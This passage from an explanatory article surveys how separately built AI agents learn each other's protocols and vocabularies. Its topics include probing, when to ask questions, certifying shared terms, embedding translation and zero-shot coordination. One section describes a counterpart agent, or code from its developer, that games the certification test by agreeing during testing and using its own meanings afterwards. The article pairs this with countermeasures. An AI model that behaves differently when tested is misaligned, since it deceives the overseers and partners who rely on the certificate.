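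Networks lose some packets even when the layout is right, so one missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Juba therefore treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, with each patch as a slot machine and each acknowledged packet as a payout. Known methods for such problems favour the patches that have done well but keep trying the others, and they waste far fewer packets than testing the patches in order.

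The two devices already share a hash function and the modified TCP, which they use to adapt to a network that has become unfamiliar to both. Two agents meeting for the first time would need another source of feedback.

Juba didn't test the design. In 2013 he thought that extensive experiments with these methods were almost certainly premature, because the algorithms were still too slow. The performance of the self-patching design would also depend heavily on the language used to write the patches, which he had not chosen. *Papers*, his list of publications up to 2026, includes no later work that builds or tests the design. Many of the later papers are about learning what actions do, so that a planning program can use them, an approach he suggested in 2013 as a third way to avoid blind search.

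DelftClaw, a more recent working system, avoids the search by having agents send each other the new protocol. Emilov (2026) describes it in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology that also starts from the slow adoption of IPv6. To change a protocol, an agent sends a written description, and each recipient uses a language model to turn it into code. The same description can produce different code each time, so Emilov tested whether the resulting programs behaved alike, using three models and four protocols. The programs reproduced the specified behaviour of a hand-written version. When agents changed the protocols themselves, two programs written by the same model still behaved the same way.

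Sending a description takes one message, whereas Juba's devices might need thousands of packets. But the agents must already share a language for the description and a working channel, so DelftClaw couldn't help a device whose packets had stopped arriving. The description may also come from an untrusted agent, so the recipient has to restrict what the resulting code can do before running it.

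## What can an agent find out by probing?

An agent that has no description of its counterpart's protocol can still probe the counterpart by choosing messages and actions for what the replies will reveal. Some probes reveal far more than others, and some do damage.

### Learning a ten-word code

Suppose the warehouse now takes ten kinds of goods, and its agent has one word for each. The delivery agent knows the ten kinds and the ten words but not which word means which kind, so 10! = 3,628,800 codes are possible.

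If the delivery agent can show the warehouse agent a crate and hear the word for its contents, nine probes are enough to learn all ten words, because the tenth must belong to the remaining kind.

An agent matching ten words to ten meanings may need as many as 45 probes if it can only guess one pair at a time, such as "'dax' means frozen", and hear yes or no. The first word can take nine guesses, because nine noes leave only one meaning. The second can take eight, and so on down to one. The average total is about 30.

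The agent can do better by asking about groups, for example whether "dax" is one of these five kinds. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining meanings, and 25 questions always settle the whole code. No yes-or-no method can guarantee fewer than 22, because 21 answers can distinguish at most 2^21, or about 2.1 million, codes. (The exact figure is log2 of 10!, which is 21.8.)

Sometimes the feedback covers a whole batch. Ten lorries arrive, the agent guesses a word for each, and it then learns only that four guesses were right. This is a version of the board game Mastermind in which no colour may repeat. *On the Query Complexity of Black-Peg AB-Mastermind* (2016) proves that learning n words can take at least n batches. *Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Number of Queries* (2013) cites a method by Ker-I Ko and Shia-Chung Teng that never takes more than 2n log2 n + 7n batches.

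| Probe | Reply | Probes that always suffice, 10 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an object | Its name | 9 | 999 |
| Ask about a group of meanings | Yes or no | 25 | 8,977 |
| Guess one pair | Yes or no | 45 | 499,500 |
| Guess the whole code | Number of words right | 136 | 26,932 |

Showing an object works best because the reply can be any of ten words, but it also assumes the most. The warehouse agent has to see the same crate and name its contents rather than its colour or owner, which is Quine's "gavagai" problem again. For the other probes, the agent has to recognize a yes, a no or a number. To ask about a group, it also needs a way to list several meanings in one message.

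### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes up the counterpart's time as well as the agent's. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) studies this delay in an ad hoc team of two. A worker walks to one of several workstations, and a fetcher has to bring the right tool without knowing which station the worker is heading for. The fetcher can ask, and the worker always answers truthfully, but asking uses up a step for both of them.

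In the paper's main example, there are three stations, and the fetcher needs six steps to reach the toolbox. Until then, its route is the same whichever tool it needs. The worker's route to station 3 differs from the other two within five steps, so by the time the fetcher reaches the toolbox, it can see whether the worker is going there. The routes to stations 1 and 2 can look the same for nine steps. Asking which of the two it is can therefore help only between steps 6 and 9, preferably at step 6. If the fetcher asks earlier, it may ask unnecessarily, because the worker's route would soon have shown the answer. If it asks later, it has to wait at the toolbox.

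Mirsky and colleagues then tried this rule on 100 larger maps, each with 400 stations. The fetcher walked to the toolbox, ruled out stations by watching the worker, and asked about half of the remaining ones at a time. It took 3.65 steps more than a fetcher that knew the destination from the start, on trips averaging 65 steps. The best method that didn't use the timing rule took 7.25 steps more.

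The rule relies on the longest time two routes could look alike, which may be unusual. In a grid described by Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a teammate's destination can stay unclear for five steps but on average becomes clear after two or three. They therefore calculate what a question is worth on average:

V(q) = E[cost] − Σ P(r) × E[cost given r]

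The first term is the expected loss on the task if the agent doesn't ask question q. The second is the expected loss after it hears the reply, averaged over the possible replies r. The agent asks only if V(q) is greater than the loss from asking.

If fetching the wrong tool wastes eight steps and asking a question takes one, the fetcher should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in eight. When two stations are equally likely, guessing wastes four steps on average, so it should ask. If the worker's route has made one station 95% likely, guessing wastes only 0.4 steps on average, and the fetcher should guess. By the same rule, a travel agent about to buy a nonrefundable $400 ticket should ask a question that takes $2 worth of the customer's attention if the chance of a mistake is above one in 200.

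In tests with 50 stations and five toolboxes, this method did about as well as simpler rules when there was no added penalty for naming more stations in a question, and much better when there was. It also asked 23% fewer questions at the highest penalty than at the lowest. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents, including one that books flights. Its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

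In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how fast an answer loses its value. They removed one fact from a task's instructions, then gave that fact to a language-model agent partway through the work. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that the agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| When the agent got the missing fact | The fact was the goal | The fact was an input, such as which data to use |
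|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The samples were small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the fall in the goal column is too steep to be chance. An agent with the wrong goal goes wrong from its first action, whereas the fetcher's first six steps are useful whatever the answer. In both cases, the agent should ask just before its actions start to depend on the reply.

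The models timed their questions badly when they could decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three have successors, which may do better.

A question can also be easy to ask but worthless, if the counterpart would give much the same reply whichever possibility is true. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a planning program doesn't know a user's preference but can make a trial proposal before the real one. The program always made a trial proposal when users would clearly reject a wrong one, and never did when their reactions would have revealed little.

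### Finding out what else a counterpart can do

A counterpart may be able to follow several conventions and have started with a poor one, but an agent that adopts the first convention it meets will never find out. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained agents to test for this. In one of their games, two players choose an action in each of 20 rounds and score only if they match, with some matches scoring more than others. When the partner stuck to the lowest-scoring action, most agents switched to it within three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent kept trying higher-scoring actions for three to six rounds.

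Where conventions differed in value, this persistence lowered the agent's score by up to 5% with partners that knew only one convention. With partners that could follow several, the agent scored 10–50% higher than agents trained by other methods. Assuming the largest loss (5%) and the smallest gain (10%), probing raises the average score if at least about a third of partners are flexible. An agent that meets mostly fixed software, such as printers, should give in sooner.

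### Probes that do damage

A probe sent to a booking service may buy a ticket. It may also leave the counterpart in a state that spoils later attempts, as with the printer that still held half a job in the previous format. Goldreich and colleagues prove that an agent can limit such damage if it can reset its counterpart and try small test cases.

A resettable counterpart returns to its starting state when it receives a particular message, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. The agent has to know the reset message in advance or search for it too. The agents' makers could agree on this message even if they agreed on nothing else.

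Resets also make answers easier to check. A counterpart with a memory can adjust later answers to fit an earlier lie. Resetting the counterpart before each question prevents this, so the agent can check its answers to related questions against each other. For some problems, this kind of check exists even though an interactive proof, which works against liars with a memory, probably doesn't. But the check depends on the counterpart forgetting, which an agent can't easily confirm from outside.

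Resetting an unfamiliar agent doesn't undo the effects of its actions. If a warehouse agent misunderstands a message and lets a shipment of fish thaw, resetting it won't refreeze the fish. An agent should therefore experiment first on tasks where mistakes matter less. Goldreich and colleagues call such trials exploration sessions. For example, an agent that needs to print 500-page documents can first try each format on a single line.

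Their theorem covers an agent that resets its counterpart before every session and splits its time between real work and trials, starting with the smallest possible trial and working upwards. Any strategy that fails will fail on some case of a fixed size, which the trials will eventually reach. The number of failures in real work then depends on the size of that case and no longer on the size of the real jobs.

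The limit can still be high. If a wrong format fails only on some ten-bit message, the agent may have to try all 2,046 messages of up to ten bits before it finds out. The theorem also requires the counterpart to treat trials exactly like real work. If a travel company let agents mark a booking as a test, they wouldn't have to pay for the ticket, but the company's software might skip the step that goes wrong in real bookings.

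If there is no reset, an agent can still start with an action it can undo. In a cooking game in *NestRL* (2026), an agent doesn't know which recipes its partner can prepare. It picks up an ingredient and watches how the partner reacts before putting food on a plate, which it can't undo. After picking up an ingredient the partner couldn't use, it switched to a suitable one in 61% of episodes. The ingredient it plated was suitable in 95%.

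### Testing whether two agents use a word alike

Nine probes are enough for the warehouse code because every crate clearly belongs to one kind. Most words are less precise. If one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases", they may agree on the obvious cases but disagree about where high risk begins, and a single example won't reveal the disagreement.

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a test that uses many examples. They build on Quine's idea of describing a word's meaning by the situations in which a speaker would accept or reject it. The test applies to one term at a time:

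1. Both agents look at the same series of events, such as posts on a website. Each event has a public identifier, so that others can look it up.
2. For each event, each agent gives a verdict on whether the term applies: yes, no or neutral. A public ledger records the verdicts.
3. The testers count the events on which both agents gave a definite verdict (k), and the contradictions among them, where one said yes and the other no (c).
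4. From these counts they calculate an upper limit on the true contradiction rate, and certify the term if this limit is low enough.

The observed rate, c/k, isn't enough by itself, because two agents that contradict each other on one event in ten may still agree on the first five. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore use the Wilson bound, a standard formula that allows for the size of the sample:

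u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p is the observed rate and z depends on how confident the testers want to be (1.645 for 95% confidence). If the agents contradict each other on 2 of 100 events, the observed rate is 2% but the bound is about 6%, so the term fails a 5% limit.

The term must also pass a coverage test. Both agents must have given a definite verdict on a minimum share of the events on which at least one did (10% in the simulations). This is a weak requirement. If one agent calls 520 posts "high-risk" and the other agrees on 52 and is neutral about the remaining 468, the agents never contradict each other and the term passes both tests.

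Once the testers have certified some terms, the agents use only those for decisions they need to agree on. They can still use other words for less important matters.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that a term that passes at 95% confidence has at least a 95% probability of having a true contradiction rate within the limit. They say this follows directly from the Wilson bound. But the Wilson bound is an approximation, and it is slightly too low when there are few contradictions.

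With no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), which falls below 5% at 52 comparisons. But a term whose true contradiction rate is exactly 5% has a 0.95^52, or 6.9%, chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, which is more than the 5% the theorem allows. An exact test needs 59 comparisons, since 0.95^59 is 4.8%. With one contradiction, a term passes under the Wilson bound after 87 comparisons and under an exact test after 93. Testers can correct the error by using the exact test, which takes only six or seven more comparisons in these cases.

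The theorem's wording causes a bigger problem. A test like this limits how often a bad term passes, but it doesn't show what share of the passing terms are good, because that also depends on how many bad ones the testers started with. If 1,000 candidate terms all have true rates just over 5%, an exact test will still pass nearly 50 of them, and every one will be over the limit.

Testing several terms also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. To be 95% confident that no bad term has passed among six, testers need 94 comparisons per term without a contradiction, instead of the 59 needed for one term. The limit applies to each term separately, so a decision that depends on five certified terms, each with a 5% contradiction rate, could go wrong up to a quarter of the time.

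### How many words are left?

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated agents with six colour words and a 5% limit. They added random noise, including reversing 1% of the definite verdicts.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement using all six words | Disagreement using certified words | Average number of words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meanings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
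| Some meanings differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Meanings chosen at random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

In 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings, no word passed, so the fall from 40.7% to 1.8% is less impressive than it looks. The procedure correctly showed that the agents shared almost no vocabulary, but it left them with almost no words to use.

In the first row, the agents meant the same thing by all six words, yet lost more than two of them on average. Noise alone made them contradict each other about 2% of the time, and a rate of 2% can't be reliably distinguished from 5% in a small sample. A word with a true contradiction rate of 2% gets through 59 comparisons without a contradiction only 30% of the time. With 400 comparisons, an exact test can allow 12 contradictions, and the same word passes about 94% of the time. Agents that want to keep most of their shared vocabulary therefore need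 hundreds of comparisons per word.

The researchers also tested real language models. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on differently labelled content moderation examples so that the copies would apply six terms differently. With a 6% limit, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The four terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", and a moderation system can't do much without them. Disagreement on new cases fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with the two that passed. But two terms and 50 test events give at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% represents only two or three contradictions.

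### When meanings drift

A certificate can go out of date when a company updates its model or an agent starts to handle a different kind of case. Schoenegger and colleagues propose recertification, in which testers repeat the test at intervals on recent events and withdraw any term that no longer passes.

In a simulation, one agent's use of a word changed partway through. When the testers kept the original list of certified words, disagreement on those words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. When they recertified the list, they found the changed word and removed it. Disagreement returned to about 2%, but the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

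Renegotiation can recover some words. The agent that has given more definite verdicts on a word keeps its meaning, the other agent adopts that meaning, and the testers try the word again on new events. This raised the average to 4.0. Schoenegger and colleagues call the method a sketch, and the rule for choosing which meaning to keep is crude, because an agent may have given more verdicts only because it has been in service longer. The agent that changes its meaning may also stop agreeing with other counterparts that used the word as it did before.

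Companies would do better to recertify agents after every update than on a fixed schedule, because an update that arrives the day after a scheduled test leaves the agents relying on an old certificate until the next test.

### Phrases and dishonest answers

Certifying individual words doesn't guarantee agreement on the phrases they form. Two agents may agree about "high" and about "risk" but still differ over "high-risk". Testers can treat the phrase as a term of its own, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million ordered pairs. At 59 comparisons each, testing every pair would take 59 million comparisons, so testers would have to choose the few phrases that important decisions depend on. A word's meaning can also depend on context. "Sensitive" may mean one thing in a medical record and another in a political post, and the test will reveal a difference only if the sample includes both.

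The procedure also assumes that agents answer honestly. A counterpart could agree with everything during the test and apply its own meaning afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues thought this was probably beyond the systems of early 2026, because an agent would have to recognize the test, keep up the deception throughout and then switch. But the counterpart's developer could do this with a few lines of ordinary code that give one set of answers to anything in the test's format and another to everything else.

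One proposal for making cheating harder is to test at random times and withhold some events. Testers should also collect both agents' verdicts before publishing either, so that the second agent can't copy the first. Because the ledger keeps every verdict, anyone can later compare what a counterpart said about a word with how it uses the word at work, where a mismatch is harder to hide.

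## Can a code be learned without asking questions?

Asking takes time and some probes do damage, so an agent may prefer to learn a code from messages that others have already exchanged. It can do this only if the messages contain some clue to their meaning.

Suppose the delivery agent gets a log of every letter the warehouse agent has used for a lorry, but no record of what the lorries held. It knows from sales figures that 60% of lorries carry frozen goods, 30% chilled and 10% dry. If B makes up 58% of the log, C 31% and A 11%, then B almost certainly means frozen, C chilled and A dry. With a log of only 50 messages, ranking the letters by frequency will put them in the right order about 97% of the time.

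If a third of the lorries carry each kind, counting can't identify the code however long the log is, because all six codes would produce the same proportions. If the shares differ only slightly, at 35%, 33% and 32%, the agent would need about 25,000 messages to be as confident as it was after 50.

The agent's own figures also have to be right. If they come from a region where chilled goods outsell frozen ones, the agent will swap the two letters and won't be able to detect the mistake from the log.

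### Recordings that show what the speaker saw

A log is far more useful if it also shows the situation in which each message was sent. In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) call learning from such a log the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem. A newcomer gets recordings of a community of agents at work. Each entry contains what the speaker saw, the message, what the listener saw and what the listener did next. The newcomer then replaces one member and has to perform well at the first attempt, because practising with the community could disrupt its work.

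Cope and McBurney compare two ways to prepare. An imitator learns to send messages and act as the old member would have. A translator first practises the task with copies of itself until they have developed their own code. Then, for each message in the recordings, it works out what it would have said in the speaker's place. If the community's speaker sent A wherever the translator would have sent X, A translates as X.

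In their first task, each of three agents on a small grid has to reach a goal square that it can see only when next to it, but another agent knows roughly where that square is. After studying 100 recorded games, both kinds of newcomer did as well as the agent they replaced. The researchers then cut the recordings down to the moments when the replaced agent was in the first two columns. The translator did as well as before, but the imitator, which now had no examples from the rest of the grid, did significantly worse.

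In the second task, two agents steer towards goals that only their partners can see. The translator did notably better when there were few recordings, and the imitator overtook it as the number rose towards 1,000. But when the researchers put a pit in the middle of the course, the imitator's score fell sharply, even with 1,000 recordings. The community's agents had steered around the pit, so the recordings had few examples of what to do near it, whereas the translator had learned this through practice.

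Cope and McBurney also recorded 70 games in which one person steered both agents. These games contained no messages, so the researchers treated each agent's move as an instruction from the other, such as "accelerate" or "turn clockwise". They then played the game themselves, following messages from a partner whose identity was hidden. The translator's messages helped them reach the goal, while the imitator's were no better than random ones.

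The translator needs a copy of the task to practise on and recordings that show what the speaker saw. Real companies' logs often don't show what the speaker saw. For example, a log of messages between two travel agents might not include the customer's original request.

### Translating from messages alone

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' codes into English without any record of what each message referred to. They first trained pairs of agents on a game in which the sender described a picture using six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver had to pick it out of ten pictures.

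A translation program then received the agents' messages and English captions for the same collection of pictures, without any indication of which caption went with which message. The program, which had already learned English, translated each message into a draft English sentence and practised recovering the message from the draft. It did the same starting from the captions.

The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Each picture had five captions, and the researchers counted the best match. The table also gives the entropy of the messages, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are.

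| Wrong pictures in the game, if the right one shows a giraffe | Entropy of messages | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category | 7.71 | 9.21 |
| Other giraffes | 6.78 | 7.41 |
| Any pictures | 7.79 | 6.85 |
| Other animals, such as cows | 9.27 | 6.08 |
| Any (untrained agents sending arbitrary messages) | 14.34 | 0.07 |

These scores are low, but the same method reached only 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those. The comparison with untrained agents is also too easy. A fluent caption for the wrong picture would probably score well above 0.07, because it would share phrases such as "a man standing next to" with the right one. A better test used a separate model to rate how well each sentence fitted its picture. Human captions averaged 0.29, the best set of translations 0.19 and translations of arbitrary messages 0.15.

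The translations usually captured the main object but missed details. Some ended with things that weren't in the picture, such as "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues think the program had adapted to captions of a certain length and added words to fill the remaining space. An agent that relied on such a translation could act on a detail its counterpart never sent, and the fluent English would show no sign of the error.

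Varied messages seem to have been harder to translate, since the score for "other animals" was low. But variety doesn't fully explain the results, because the least varied messages had only the second-highest score. The researchers suggest that telling different categories apart led agents to signal what kind of thing a picture showed, as captions do.

The method assumes that the messages and the English text are about the same things in similar proportions. The sender and receiver also used the same pretrained vision network, which Levy and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the result applies. A translation program for one pair of agents is of little use for the next. When the researchers trained new pairs on the same game, the pictures that translated well differed from pair to pair.

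### Matching meanings by their similarities

Equally frequent meanings may still differ in how they relate to one another. Suppose the delivery agent rates the similarity of frozen and chilled goods at 0.8, chilled and dry goods at 0.3, and frozen and dry goods at 0.1. It finds that the warehouse agent treats A and C as similar to degree 0.8, B and C to degree 0.3, and A and B to degree 0.1. C belongs to both of the more similar pairs, so it must mean chilled. A is more similar to C than B is, so A means frozen and B means dry. The agent couldn't have told frozen from chilled if both had been equally similar to dry goods.

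Language models contain millions of such similarities. A model can represent a text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar texts have similar embeddings. Embeddings from two models aren't directly comparable, because the numbers depend on each model's design and random starting point. But the similarities between texts may be much the same in both. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike in this respect as they improve.

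Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this to translate embeddings from one model to another without a single pair known to represent the same text. Their program, vec2vec, studies a million embeddings from each model, taken from different texts. It looks for a translation that meets three requirements:

- Another network can't distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones.
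- Translating an embedding there and back returns the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

The return trip isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always confused the words for "frozen" and "chilled" would swap them again on the way back and recover the original message. When Jha and colleagues removed the similarity requirement for one pair of models, the share of texts that vec2vec matched correctly fell from 91% to zero.

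The program needed many embeddings to train on. It matched 1% of texts correctly with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, 81% with 50,000, and 92% with a million. Training usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a method that needs much less computation and works like the example with the three goods. Earlier programs for matching words across languages could use word frequencies, but few sentences occur more than once. Dar's program therefore sorts each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters of similar texts and measures how similar the clusters are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of clusters that best aligns the two sets of similarities. Using the paired clusters as landmarks, it locates every other text by its similarity to them. Finally, it fits a simple linear translation and refines it over many rounds.

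With about 26,000 sentences per model, the method matched 96–100% of texts correctly in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. But Dar tested it only on sentences from one source, and it assumes that both models' texts come from the same distribution.

### Does this work only for similar systems?

Jha and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct test, because three of their models share a base model, BERT. They trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia, then tested it on similar text, tweets and medical records. The table gives the share of texts matched correctly, from the worst pair of models to the best. Each tweet was matched against 800 candidates, and each of the other texts against 8,192.

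| Test material | Different bases, vec2vec | Same base, vec2vec | Same base, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

Models with the same base hardly needed a translation, and on medical records some pairs did much better without one. One pair matched 98% of records with the original embeddings and 54% after vec2vec translated them. Models with different bases matched almost nothing without a translation. Vec2vec helped them greatly, but it was unreliable on material unlike its training text.

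The training was also less likely to work for an unrelated pair than for a related one. Jha and colleagues ran it 15 times for each pair. Fourteen runs reached 80% accuracy for the related pair, but only three did for the unrelated pair. The researchers could pick out the good runs because they knew the right answers. An agent without paired examples would need another way to tell that its translation was wrong.

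Vec2vec did worse still at translating to and from CLIP, a model that learned from pictures as well as text, matching between 0% and 72% of texts depending on the other model. A difference in size mattered much less. Vec2vec matched about 90% of texts between one of the small BERT models and Qwen, which is 37 times larger, although it had only 1,024 candidates to choose from.

Two systems can develop similar representations even when they learn from different texts in different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. For each pair of languages, they used about 4,000 translated sentences to find a single rotation that maps one model's internal representations onto the other's. With this rotation, they matched new sentences to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared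 with 0.2% without it.

The rotation also transferred facts between models. Zhou and colleagues took an English model's internal representation of a country, rotated it and inserted it into a German model that was completing a sentence about another country's capital. In 85% of cases, the German model became more likely to name the first country's capital. A random replacement had the same effect about half the time.

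The models' representations were more alike when the models had more training data and when their languages had similar grammar. This supports the idea that models converge because they learn about the same world. But Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to find their rotation, and they didn't test whether a program could find it without those sentences.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a more exact condition for one family of models, which learn by treating two inputs as views of the same thing. It proves that these models, when trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. Two cameras filming the same lorry would provide such pairs. Pairs made by distorting one photograph in two ways don't meet the condition,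 and a model trained on them learns a representation specific to photographs.

Similar training data therefore helps, but it matters more that both systems have learned the same relations between things. Agents built on language models usually have, but they also share English, so they seldom need to learn each other's codes this way. The method would help most with an agent that has no human language, but there is the least evidence that it works with agents of that kind.

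An agent would also need access to its counterpart's embeddings, which A2A, for example, doesn't provide. Companies have a good reason to keep them private, because whatever helps a friendly counterpart learn a code by observation also helps an eavesdropper. Using only translated embeddings, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, depending on the models.

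### What a few shared examples add

Wireless network engineers have studied the same mismatch under the name semantic channel equalization. Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024), in *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, used a game in which one agent sees a treasure on a grid and guides a scout towards it. Each message is a pair of numbers that gives a point on a plane, and the scout moves up, down, left or right depending on which region the point falls in. Agents that learned separately divided the plane differently, so a point that meant "up" to the sender might mean "left" to the scout.

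The researchers calculated simple transformations, each moving points from one of the sender's regions into one of the scout's. With these corrections, mismatched agents did almost as well as agents that had learned together. They did best when the program chose the correction that led to the most useful move, even if that correction didn't preserve the exact meaning. But someone had to identify the regions and know which move each one stood for, which is most of what an unfamiliar agent would want to find out.

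Later work replaces that knowledge with paired examples called "semantic pilots". Both agents process the same data, and a program learns from the resulting pairs to convert one agent's representations into the other's. *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) obtains the pairs in a calibration phase before the agents start work. According to *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2025), the data can be public and doesn't need labels, so neither side has to reveal anything private. Two companies could agree on a set of public photographs much more easily than on a complete vocabulary.

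If a newcomer can also get feedback, it may need even less in common with the others. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) added new vision networks to groups that already had a code for a picture game. The newcomers practised with the group and found out after each round whether they had succeeded. When messages were 64 numbers long, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy. Among networks that learned a code together, those with similar representations did no better than those with different ones.

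But most of these networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, and their codes worked less well outside it. Pairs of different networks chose the right picture 99% of the time on familiar kinds of object, 82% on new kinds and 26% on a set of small, blurry images.

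## Can agents trained apart understand each other at first meeting?

An agent that can't ask, watch or practise before it starts work has to rely on its training. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working successfully with a partner the agent has never met or trained with. The usual way of teaching agents to communicate works against this because it rewards a pair only for agreeing with each other.

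### How training produces private codes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Suppose the delivery agent and the warehouse agent learn together in this way. At first, the delivery agent sends letters at random and the warehouse agent opens bays at random. Eventually, the delivery agent sends B for frozen goods and the warehouse agent happens to open the frozen bay. Both get a reward, so each becomes slightly more likely to do the same again. After thousands of deliveries, B means frozen. In another training run, C might have come to mean frozen instead.

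Self-play means training or testing agents with copies of themselves or with their regular partners. Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, compared partners trained together with partners trained apart while studying whether agents would develop messages about themselves. Each of two agents had a private state with three possible values, and had to act correctly on both its own state and its partner's. They could exchange six tokens or stay silent. Messages raised the average accuracy of partners trained together from about 0.65 to 0.94, a gain of 0.288. The researchers then combined senders and receivers from ten training runs in 90 new pairings. The average gain from messages was 0.001, and in 51 of the 90 pairings messages lowered accuracy.

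A stranger's token can be worse than silence because the receiver assumes it means what its old partner meant by it, and acts on that. Some pairs benefited because their codes happened to overlap, but others did worse by about as much. An average near zero is expected, since strangers with randomly chosen codes do no better than guessing.

A dictionary between two codes may not be enough for separately trained agents to understand each other, because the agents may differ in more than their labels. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), messages helped steer a vehicle towards a goal. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their training partners and 14.4% of the time with strangers. The best relabelling the researchers could construct left at least 77% of that gap. The messages mixed information about where the goal was and how to steer, so a message in one code may have had no exact equivalent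 in another.

### Other-Play and the tenth lever

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that have to swerve to avoid each other. In self-play, some pairs learn to swerve left and others right. Either habit works perfectly in training, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider a similar case, in which several firms build self-driving cars that have to deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic. They explain their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1.0, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9.

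Self-play always ends up on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, because they pay more than the tenth and the pair can settle on a particular one during training. Strangers haven't had that chance, so if both pick a 1.0 lever at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time. It would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.2.

Other-Play makes an agent discover this in training. Ordinary self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that earn the highest joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play changes the target to

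average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping levers 3 and 7. In each training game, the agent's partner has the same strategy but a differently labelled set of levers. An agent that favours lever 3 finds its partner pulling any of the nine. Only the 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so the agent learns to choose it.

Designers must first give the program a list of the game's symmetries (relabellings that leave the game unchanged), which are hard to find in a complicated game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), a successor to this work, has a program learn them, along with some equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

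Other-Play also leaves many conventions in place. It rules out those that depend on choosing between interchangeable options, but two strategies can be incompatible without being relabelled versions of each other. This became clear in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers often use to test zero-shot coordination. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. Together they play cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number.

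Other-Play stops agents from giving green a special role because the colours are interchangeable. It doesn't treat the numbers as interchangeable, and agents trained with it consistently learned to use number hints as a signal to play a card. When researchers gave some agents a bonus for colour hints early in training, they developed a colour-based convention instead. An ordinary Other-Play agent averaged 21.77 points with agents from separate runs of the same program, but only 4.05 with one of the colour-hinting agents.

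Most cross-play tests compare runs of one program that differ only in their random starting points. Agents from two companies would differ in much more. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well zero-shot coordination methods work despite such differences in implementation.

### Off-belief learning

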